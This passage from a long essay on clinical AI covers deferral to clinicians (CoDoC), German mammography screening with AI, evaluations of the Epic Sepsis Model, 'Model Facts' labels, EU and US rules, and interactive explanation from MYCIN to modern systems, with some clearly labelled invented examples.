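Developers can use past cases to learn when clinicians do better than the AI, instead of setting a threshold by hand. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues do this with CoDoC, a system that works alongside an existing diagnostic model, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023). As Analytics India Magazine explains, CoDoC compares the model's accuracy with the doctors' at different values of the model's confidence score. For a new patient, it uses the score to decide whether to accept the model's reading or leave the decision to the clinicians.

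Here is an invented example with 1,000 past patients:

| Model's cancer score | Patients | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 700 | 7 | 14 | Model |
| Middle | 200 | 30 | 12 | Clinicians |
| High | 100 | 3 | 5 | Model |

The model alone makes 40 errors and the clinicians alone make 31. If the clinicians decide only the middle group, the total falls to 22 errors, and they read 200 cases instead of 1,000. The combination works because the model and the clinicians make mistakes on different patients.

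Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC was more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone in screening for breast cancer and tuberculosis. Google DeepMind, which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the medical setting as hypothetical, so this is evidence about what deferral could achieve, not about what happened to patients. The example above counts only errors, and a Thai clinic would also have to account for the trip and the wait before using such a table.

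CoDoC also depends on the confidence score. If a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence for a disease that wasn't in its training data, CoDoC may accept it, so CoDoC doesn't replace the detection methods dermatology researchers have tried. What it learns from past cases can also go out of date. When researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the new data differed from the old and they had to reset the system's thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

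### Unmarked mammograms in Germany

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists used a form of deferral in routine breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either found something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall her for more tests.

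The AI, made by the Berlin company Vara, marked only the examinations it could classify with confidence. In the group screened with AI, it tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal. It classed another 1.5% as highly suspicious, but showed an alert for one of these only if the radiologist had first judged it unsuspicious. It left the remaining 39% or so unmarked, and the radiologists read them as usual.

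Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two used it. The table shows the results per 1,000 women, before and after a statistical adjustment for differences between the groups:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
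| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists with AI detected 17.6% more cancers (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled 2.5% fewer women, though the difference in recalls could easily be chance. Without adjustment, they recalled 16% more women. The claim that radiologists with AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the adjustment.

The comparison needed adjustment because radiologists used the AI viewer for 59% of the examinations tagged normal but only 53% of the others, so the AI group contained more easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists had read the images. This can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, a radiologist might have opened the AI viewer when a mammogram looked difficult in a way that the AI's prediction didn't capture.

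The team checked for leftover bias with a placebo analysis, in which the AI should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain a good part of the 17.6%. A trial that randomly assigned women to the two groups would largely avoid this problem.

It is also unclear how much the extra detections helped. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and doesn't always become dangerous. Invasive cancers increased by 0.4 per 1,000, with an interval from −0.2 to 1.0.

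The normal tags also created a risk that radiologists would look less closely and miss cancers. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 on the others. Among examinations tagged normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (about 13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (about 23 per 100,000). At the control group's rate, they would have found about 16 more cancers in the AI group. The difference may be due to chance or to the choice of viewer, but it would also be expected if the tags made radiologists less careful. By comparison, 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted an alert, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

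The mammography AI left a much larger share of cases undecided than the Thai system did, but this caused no extra trips. Two radiologists were going to read every mammogram anyway, so an unmarked examination needed no explanation or referral. Thai nurses had no specialist with them and had to find out what to do next.

### What the nurse needs to know

A nurse who sees only "ungradable" can't tell whether to adjust the lamp, try again or send the patient away. A useful message would give the reason for the refusal, what might fix it and who should act next:

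| Reason | What might fix it | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Image too dark or blurred | Better lighting or a steadier second photograph | The nurse, immediately |
| Pupil too small | Drops to widen the pupil, then another photograph | A member of staff who may give the drops |
| Clouding that looks like a cataract | No further photograph | An eye specialist, in person |
| Unclear after a second attempt | Review of the image and medical records | A named remote specialist, by a stated date |

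One American clinic already had a procedure for ungradable images. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) describes a study of 1,052 patients in which anyone with an ungradable image was given pupil-widening drops straight away, and a person also checked every image.

The third case shows why the reason for a refusal matters medically. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an Indian study of 686 eyes, human graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. The AI rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract. A patient with a cataract could therefore get a retinopathy result from a cloudy image and no advice to have the cataract examined. A refusal that gave the right reason would have been more useful than that result.

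A quality filter that produces only a single score can't supply these reasons, so developers would have to train it on images labelled with what went wrong. Even with the existing filter, a clinic can decide who reviews the refused images and how soon. The nurse can then tell the patient that nobody has found disease, that a specialist will look at the photograph by Friday, and that the patient doesn't need to travel unless the clinic calls.

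## The hospital sepsis alert and the rules on stating a system's limits

Nurses in the Thai clinics could at least see when the screening system had no answer for a patient. A hospital warning system usually gives every patient a score, even when the score is of little use, so staff have to learn its limits another way. The Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, shows how difficult that can be. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are common in other illnesses.

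Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. It included its sepsis prediction model in that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's records. The records covered 27,697 patients over ten months in 2018 and 2019, according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

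Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, a trade news article, gives the results at an alert threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommends. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
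|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 157 |
| No alert | 47 | 773 |

About one alert in eight was right. Staff who trusted the silence of the system would have overlooked 47 patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but the model already missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and would then miss even more. The choice of threshold can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Epic also said that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it, which is a stronger point that later results support.

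Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers seem to have reported the same result as a weakness, because 183 is only about 7% of the patients with sepsis. Both descriptions are fair. Saving even a few of the 183 through early treatment would matter a great deal, but the alert appeared in about 6,900 hospital stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of the 183.

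### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and ignored scores that rose only after a clinician had acted.

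The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the likely reasons for its poor performance. An invented patient shows the effect:

- 10:00: the patient's blood pressure falls, but the score stays below the threshold.
- 10:30: a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics.
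- 10:45: the order raises the score, and an alert appears.
- 11:00: the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis.

This alert counts as a success with 15 minutes' warning if any alert before 11:00 is accepted, but as a miss if only alerts that come before the doctor acts are accepted. The doctor would also call it a miss, because they learned nothing from it.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Kamran and colleagues that measured this effect. The original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the analysis included only predictions made before treatment began. Much of the model's apparent performance may therefore have come from clinicians' own suspicions of sepsis.

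### One updated model, many accuracy figures

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of logistic regression, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, and it did better than the original at all four. When they set each version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the company hadn't overstated it.

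Two other teams evaluated the new version in silent mode, in which clinicians don't see the scores. Dutta and colleagues used 198,494 visits to nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, used 31,951 visits to three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC changed a great deal with the method, even within the same hospitals:

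| Evaluation | What the team counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | All visits, research definition of sepsis | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | All visits, Medicare-based definition | 0.94 |
| Dutta and colleagues | All visits, CDC surveillance definition | 0.85 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Only patients admitted through the emergency department, research definition | 0.75 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | One score per visit | 0.86 |
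| Tuttle and colleagues | Scores at every hour of the visit | 0.62 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Scores at every hour, with repeat alerts muted | 0.53 |

The choice of patients explains the fall from 0.89 to 0.75. In 68% of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. Many of these patients presumably had minor problems, such as a sprained ankle, and are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Doctors need more help with patients ill enough to admit, and the model is worse at distinguishing which of those have sepsis.

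How likely an alert is to be right also depends on the definition of sepsis. The Medicare-based definition gave the highest AUROC, but only 1.2% of visits met it, compared with 2.9% for the research definition. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 7% of alerts were right under the Medicare-based definition and 11% under the research definition. A hospital that picked the definition with the highest AUROC would therefore have a larger share of alerts that were false.

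The last three rows depend on how an evaluation treats a model that produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues first used one score per visit, as most evaluations do. They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. If a patient developed sepsis in the twentieth hour, a false alarm in the third hour wasn't counted. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alarm, since half of them left within five hours.

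A nurse has no such hindsight and has to decide at each alert whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the scores hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Other teams got better results for individual predictions. Dutta and colleagues, for example, report an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, but they had trained the model on their own hospitals' patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after arrival and then averaged the results, so the model could not score higher just by predicting more sepsis early in a visit, when most of it appears.

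Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to protect staff from overload, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell almost to chance. They suggest this is because an early false alarm silences a later, correct one. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the muted version, since its nurses will use that one.

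Even a good AUROC wouldn't show that the alert saves lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one before-and-after study of the original model, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the alert came into use. They warn that staff may also have begun to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If staff start diagnosing 50 milder cases as well, and one of those patients dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even if the alert has saved nobody.

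### Explaining the decisions behind a system

An explanation of a single alert would include none of this information. Even a faithful list of the findings that raised a patient's score might not show that the evaluation had counted alerts that came after the doctor's diagnosis. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, call the missing part an institutional explanation. It covers the human decisions behind a system: what its makers wanted it to do, which patients and clinicians they had in mind, how they tested it in real use, and when someone will test it again.

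They think clinicians need this before accuracy figures, which the Validation View relies on, or post-hoc explanations can mean much to them. One of their examples is a woman who had finished a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A system predicted that another round would make her cancer less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to have it. The doctors couldn't tell her how the system's makers had trained it, which cancers it predicted best or when it was last evaluated. A heat map or a list of influential findings would not have answered those questions.

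Theunissen and Browning also argue that an institutional explanation has to specify when it applies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used another Epic model to predict which patients would get worse, although nobody had independently tested it for this use. Theunissen and Browning consider that defensible when doctors knew very little about the disease. Eight months later, doctors knew more, and both the virus and the patients had changed, so continuing without an independent test was much harder to justify.

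They are less convincing on the pneumonia model. They argue that a readable model would hardly have helped the doctors who were puzzled by the asthma rule, because the doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed the usual care. That is true, but the researchers thought to ask about the care only because they had seen the rule. An institution can't explain an assumption it hasn't noticed, so it needs to inspect the model as well as explain its design.

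An institution that explains a system may also be selling it. Epic said its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, while the Michigan researchers worried that it was opaque. Both could be right, because documents that a hospital's technical staff can request may never reach a nurse or an outside researcher. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports Singh's view that Epic's models deserve more scrutiny because the company also controls the platform that competing models have to run on. An institution's explanation is therefore most useful when someone outside the company can check it.

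### A label for the sepsis alert

A team at Duke University in North Carolina tried to fit the essentials on one page. It had built a model that predicts, on admission, whether a patient will die in hospital, so that conversations about palliative care and the goals of treatment could start early. At a planning meeting, someone asked whether the hospital could also use the model to decide who should get an intensive care bed.

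The team saw a risk in the seemingly harmless question because they remembered the asthma patients. This model also assumes that patients receive the usual care, so if its scores are used to assign intensive care beds, a patient whom intensive care would save may get a low score and be denied a bed. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes an early fact sheet for the model that warns against this use.

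Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, developed the idea into the "Model Facts" label, which resembles the product information for food and drugs. It has seven fields:

- *Name, locale and version* identify the model and the place the label applies to. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label.
- *Summary* describes what the model does.
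- *Mechanism* covers how it calculates the risk score.
- *Validation and performance* gives test results, including local ones, and the patients they apply to.
- *Uses and directions* sets out the task the model is for.
- *Warnings* lists situations in which clinicians shouldn't use it.
- *Other information* links to publications and further detail.

Sendak and colleagues consider the uses and warnings the most neglected. Their example is a label for Duke's own sepsis model. The label warns staff not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let it assign treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues also point out that the AUROC gives no guidance to a clinician who has just received an alert.

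Here is a short label for the new version of Epic's model at the University of Michigan. The performance figures come from Wong and colleagues, the inputs come from Dutta and colleagues, and the directions are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name, locale and version | Epic Sepsis Model, version 2, tuned for the University of Michigan's hospital |
| Summary | Every 15 minutes, gives each adult in the emergency department or on a ward a score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. |
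| Mechanism | Boosted trees that use age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures |
| Validation and performance | Tested on 32,642 visits from November 2024 to March 2025. At a threshold of 14, it flags 60% of the sepsis cases it can score. Of every 100 patients it flags, about 13 have sepsis. |
| Uses and directions | After an alert, examine the patient and decide whether to order tests. |
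| Warnings | In the first hour, the score is unreliable without a blood count. No alert does not rule out sepsis. Do not start treatment on the score alone. Do not copy the threshold from another hospital. |
| Other information | The test did not measure whether the alert reduces deaths. Person responsible and date of the next local test: to be completed by the hospital. |

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A score of 30 would therefore set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

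The warning about the blood count affects many more patients than it seems to. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left them out of the test. If a hospital counts these patients as missed, the model's sensitivity is:

0.60 × 0.70 = 42%

Clinicians may have recognised many of these patients without help, since they were already very ill. But an emergency department nurse who reads "60%" will assume that the figure includes those patients.

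A label also has to reach the people who need it. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke produces Model Facts sheets for its machine learning projects. Participants in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted this information inside the software, where they could see it at any time. They also preferred familiar statistical terms, such as false positives, to developers' jargon.

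### Do stated limits change decisions?

Sendak and colleagues presented their label as a proposal that still needed rigorous testing. Similar boxes for drugs had already done well in several randomised trials, but a drug label helps someone choose a treatment, while a nurse has to judge individual alerts.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study that compared five ways of informing 272 participants about an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but describing how it had performed on earlier cases like the current one did, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

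An invented example shows why this can help. A system diagnoses 900 ordinary patients with 90% accuracy and 100 unusual patients with 50% accuracy, so its overall accuracy is 86%. A doctor is right 70% of the time with either group.

- If the doctor sees only the 86%, the best policy is always to follow the system. This gives 860 correct diagnoses.
- If the doctor sees the accuracy for similar patients, the best policy is to follow the system for the ordinary patients and overrule it for the unusual ones. This gives 810 + 70 = 880.

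The total rises by only two percentage points, but 20 more of the 100 unusual patients get the right diagnosis. The overall figure can't produce this benefit because it is the same for every patient.

The paper is about physicians, but its summary refers to the people in the study only as participants. The result is therefore better evidence about how people use AI advice in general than about what would happen on a ward. The participants made better decisions but didn't report understanding the system any better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure to it rather than explanation.

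An accuracy figure for similar cases depends on how someone defines "similar", and there may be few close matches. If the system was right for 14 of 20 similar patients, its accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. The system should therefore show the number of patients alongside the accuracy figure. For an unknown condition there may be no similar cases, and saying so would be a useful warning. But a system that groups a fungal infection with moles would look up its record on moles and display a reassuring figure.

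Another option is to show clinicians the earlier cases themselves. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), physicians reading chest X-rays were right 45% of the time without AI, 64% with the AI's diagnosis alone, and 70% with a retrieval tool as well. They still did much worse when the AI was wrong, so the extra material had not eliminated over-reliance. For clinicians like those in Toronto, who have no time to study similar patients, a single figure with the number of cases it is based on would be more practical.

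### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most direct legal duties. Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile (2025), in *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship*, explain three of its articles, and their reading suggests that clinicians would see rather little as a result:

| Article | What it requires | What it gives the clinician |
|---|---|---|
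| 13 | High-risk systems must be transparent enough for those who use them, and come with instructions on their capabilities and characteristics | Instructions that help to explain the output, if the hospital passes them on |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | A role in checking the output, but no particular kind of explanation |
| 86 | People affected by certain decisions can ask what part a high-risk AI system played | Nothing for most medical AI, because the article doesn't cover medical devices |

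Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, expect most or all AI systems in health care to count as high-risk. But hospitals can't rely on the duties for high-risk systems yet. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring a label like Duke's. Whether it helps a nurse depends on what the hospital does with the instructions, which could run to many pages and sit in an office. As Giorgetti and colleagues point out, Article 14 seems unable to work without some explanation of the system's output, because people can't oversee an output they can't interpret. They think the legislators left the details open partly because experts disagree about what a useful explanation contains.

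The gap in Article 86 matters more to patients. Ploug and Holm list questions that a patient might reasonably ask, such as how good the AI is, who developed it, and whether anyone has validated it on people like them. A label could include all three answers, none of which can be found in a feature attribution. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but Giorgetti and colleagues find it unclear what that information should include.

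Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. If the sepsis alert listed the patient's abnormal findings, a nurse could check them, but she still couldn't tell how often such alerts are right. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which isn't legally binding, calls for explanations that are valid, meaningful and useful to the people who operate a system.

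There is a reasonable case for keeping such duties light. Writing and updating documents takes money that small developers can least afford and that might do more good if spent on testing. If clinicians don't act on a statement of overall accuracy, requiring companies to display one will do little for patient care. A detailed list of required facts could also make a poor format permanent before anyone knows which facts help.

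However, an accuracy figure can help whoever at the hospital decides whether to switch the alert on, which threshold to set and which wards to include, even if it has no effect on a nurse or doctor responding to an alert. The market may not supply that information, because a hospital that already runs on Epic's software can't easily switch to a competitor with better documentation. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test every model themselves, but note that many install such tools without doing so. Unlike advocates of lighter rules, Singh called for more regulatory oversight.

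The sepsis alert suggests that what a disclosure rule requires companies to state matters more than how much it requires. Epic stated an accuracy figure for its original model, and the figure was correct by Epic's own definition, so a law that required only an accuracy figure would have changed nothing. A more useful rule would require the company to state which patients it tested, how it defined sepsis, whether it counted alerts that came after a clinician had acted, and for which patients the score is unreliable. The company already has these facts, and they would fit on one page. The hospital could then add its own results, starting with the share of its sepsis patients who fall ill before the score can be trusted.

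## From MYCIN to language models, clinicians and systems in dialogue

A one-page label covers only the questions its writers expected. A nurse with a different question about a sepsis alert has to find a colleague to ask. Some medical programs could answer follow-up questions fifty years ago. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. A doctor could interrupt it at any point and ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion.

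### The WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN's developers wrote down what experts knew as if-then rules, rather than having the system learn from patient records. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues (a revised version of a 1977 paper), gives an example: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the rule supports its conclusion if its conditions definitely hold.

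MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude an identity. If it had not yet established whether a rule's condition held, doing so became a new goal, and it either tried further rules or prompted the doctor for the answer. It stored every goal and rule in a "history tree". The WHY command moved up this tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down towards the evidence.

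In one sample consultation, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and displayed the rule it was trying:

- *Already established*: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, which means it can grow with or without oxygen.
- *Still needed*: whether the patient caught the infection outside hospital.
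- *Conclusion if so*: strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria.

A second WHY showed that the category would help to identify the organism. The doctor then typed HOW to ask where "facultative" came from, and the program cited another rule, with a certainty of 0.8. When the doctor asked the same about the staining result, the program replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered. A doctor who had typed the wrong result would discover the mistake from this reply.

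The certainty factors show how doubt carried through the chain. MYCIN treated a set of conditions as only as certain as the least certain one, then multiplied that by the rule's own factor. If the infection came from outside hospital, the certainty that this rule gave to the Enterobacteriaceae would be:

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

A doctor could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. The program looked for rules that would have led to that conclusion and reported why they had not applied. In one example, the *Neisseria* rule could not apply because the organism was a rod.

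These explanations were faithful, because the program displayed the same rules it had used. They began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language Lisp, and the team realised that doctors would find an English version useful. The team was also influenced by a 1973 essay by Gorry, whose group had built a program for kidney failure that made good decisions. Gorry wanted programs to show an expert the steps of a deduction "so that he can correct one or more of them".

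However, MYCIN could not give the medical reason for a rule. A doctor who wanted to know why the site of infection mattered would only get the rule again. This was worst for students, who did not already know most of the rules. The program also did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to spell out the subject of every question. Some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and had asked before.

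Hospitals never used MYCIN in routine care, although it gave good explanations. Holzinger, Langs and colleagues suggest in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (2019) that this may have been because it was a stand-alone system and its rules took so much effort to maintain.

### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

MYCIN's developers still believed that doctors wanted explanations. *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) studied what doctors needed and expected from such programs. According to the project's history, the 200 physicians surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement. Few of them can have had much experience with consultation programs, so, as in Trondheim, what they expected to need may differ from what they would have found useful.

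*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* similarly argues that most physicians would reject a program of that period if it only collected data and gave a final answer. Miller and Masarie (1990) named this design in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. The doctor enters the facts of the case and waits passively for the program's answer, like someone consulting the oracle at Delphi. They argue that this overambitious model contributed to the limited spread of diagnostic programs.

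They had worked on such a program themselves: INTERNIST-1, a system for diagnosis in internal medicine. It was part of a project that began in 1971, according to *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2009). Its successor, QMR, gave doctors much more control over the consultation, and *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* attributes the redesign to the belief that the oracle model should be abandoned.

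Other researchers had the doctor propose a diagnosis or treatment first. Greg Cooper, who later led the comparison of pneumonia models, built NESTOR, a program that critiqued a doctor's suspected diagnoses of calcium disorders. Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, to critique a doctor's treatment plan and explain any disagreement.

MYCIN answered the WHY command by displaying the readable rules it used, so its explanations were faithful but inflexible. A neural network has no such rules to display. Language models are far easier to converse with and give more flexible explanations, but a doctor who asks one for its reasons gets newly generated text that may leave out what decided the answer.

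### Letting clinicians answer back

Gorry's idea that experts should correct a program's reasoning has returned as *mutual explanation*. Bruckert and colleagues propose a dialogue in small steps, in which the system explains an output, the clinician corrects the explanation, and the developers or the software revise the model accordingly. Clinicians can't do this with a black-box model alone, because they don't know which rules it has learned.

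One way to give them something to correct is LIME, a popular post-hoc method. It makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, records what the black-box model predicts for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. It looks for the formula *g* that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly *g* reproduces the black-box model *f* for data close to this patient's, with π defining what counts as close. Ω measures how complicated *g* is. In an example that Bruckert and colleagues use, LIME shows that sneezing and a headache raised a model's confidence that a patient had flu, while the absence of fatigue lowered it.

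A doctor might object that many of her flu patients come in before they feel tired. Changing the weight for fatigue in LIME's formula would not change the model, because the formula only approximates it. Someone has to turn her objection into a form that training can use, for example by adding data from confirmed flu patients without fatigue. The additive pneumonia model has a major advantage here, because redrawing its graph for asthma changes the model itself.

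Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera (2022), in *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message*, argue that information has to be intelligible in both directions, and propose a test for each:

- *From person to machine*: if the machine performs better with a person's knowledge, that knowledge was intelligible to the machine.
- *From machine to person*: if a person refutes the machine's explanation, the explanation was intelligible to the person.

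They illustrate the first test with two kinds of points scattered across a blank page. A machine can do little better than guess which kind a new point will be. If a geographer adds the coastlines of a world map, the map shows that all the points of one kind are ports, and accuracy rises to 100%.

The second test makes sense because showing that an explanation is wrong normally requires understanding it, whereas people may accept an explanation without understanding it. For instance, when clinicians accepted a pneumonia prediction whose heat map highlighted the collar bones, their agreement was no evidence that they had learned anything from the map. The test also needs a strict definition of refuting, since a doctor who rejects an explanation because she has misread it hasn't understood it.

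Srinvasan and colleagues accept that some tools don't need explanations. They cite Google's retinal screening system as an example because it has been field-tested and helps with triage where clinicians see thousands of patients a day. But nurses in the Thai clinics did need an explanation of why the system had rejected a photograph.

Tim Miller's idea of giving clinicians evidence for and against each possibility resembles what NESTOR did in the 1980s. Miller's approach requires less than mutual explanation does, because clinicians don't have to correct the system and it doesn't have to recommend anything.

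In *Explainable AI in medicine*, Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025) set out three requirements in order of difficulty. Explanations should suit the user and the situation, they should come from a genuine dialogue, and the system should eventually have the social abilities needed to take part in a team. Räz and colleagues think the first may be achievable soon and the others only much later.

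Even the first is hard, because either staff must tell the system who is using it and in what situation, which is extra work, or the system must work this out itself, which no current system can do reliably. Five professions, four departments and three levels of urgency would already make 60 combinations. Räz and colleagues point out that hospitals separate many of these situations anyway, so a simpler system for each department might be enough.

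### A stroke patient with each kind of system

Räz and colleagues describe an imaginary patient, Mr Smith, who is 73 and takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an irregular heartbeat. At breakfast his right arm goes weak and he can't speak properly. He reaches hospital at 08:40 and scores 10 out of 42 on a scale of stroke severity. Scans show no bleeding, a blocked artery on the left side of the brain, and a large area of tissue that doctors could still save. The team rules out a clot-dissolving drug because of the anticoagulant and decides to remove the clot mechanically. By 09:15 Mr Smith is on his way to the procedure.

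A current one-way system would highlight the affected region of the brain. This would give the neuroradiologist a quick overview but wouldn't save her any time, since she would still have to check the smaller vessels and the back of the brain. Suppose, going beyond the original scenario, that the system also recommends the clot-dissolving drug because Mr Smith arrived early and isn't bleeding. It has no access to his medication list, so it won't warn a doctor who has forgotten that he takes an anticoagulant.

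With an interactive system, the doctor could ask what risk of bleeding the recommendation is based on. The system would show that it has no information about medication. Once she enters the anticoagulant, it could withdraw the recommendation and show how the scans relate to the option of removing the clot instead. The exchange might take half a minute. It corrects the advice for this patient, and the question about bleeding might also remind a forgetful doctor to check the medication list.

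An interactive system has to use what doctors tell it without accepting all of it, because some of it may be false. Suppose Mr Smith's doctor says that the weakness on his right side dates from an earlier stroke. His arm and leg account for 6 of the 10 points in his stroke score, so a system that accepted her statement might treat this as a mild stroke with a score of 4. A better system would reply that his records mention no earlier stroke and ask her to check with his wife.

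### What interaction offers and what it costs

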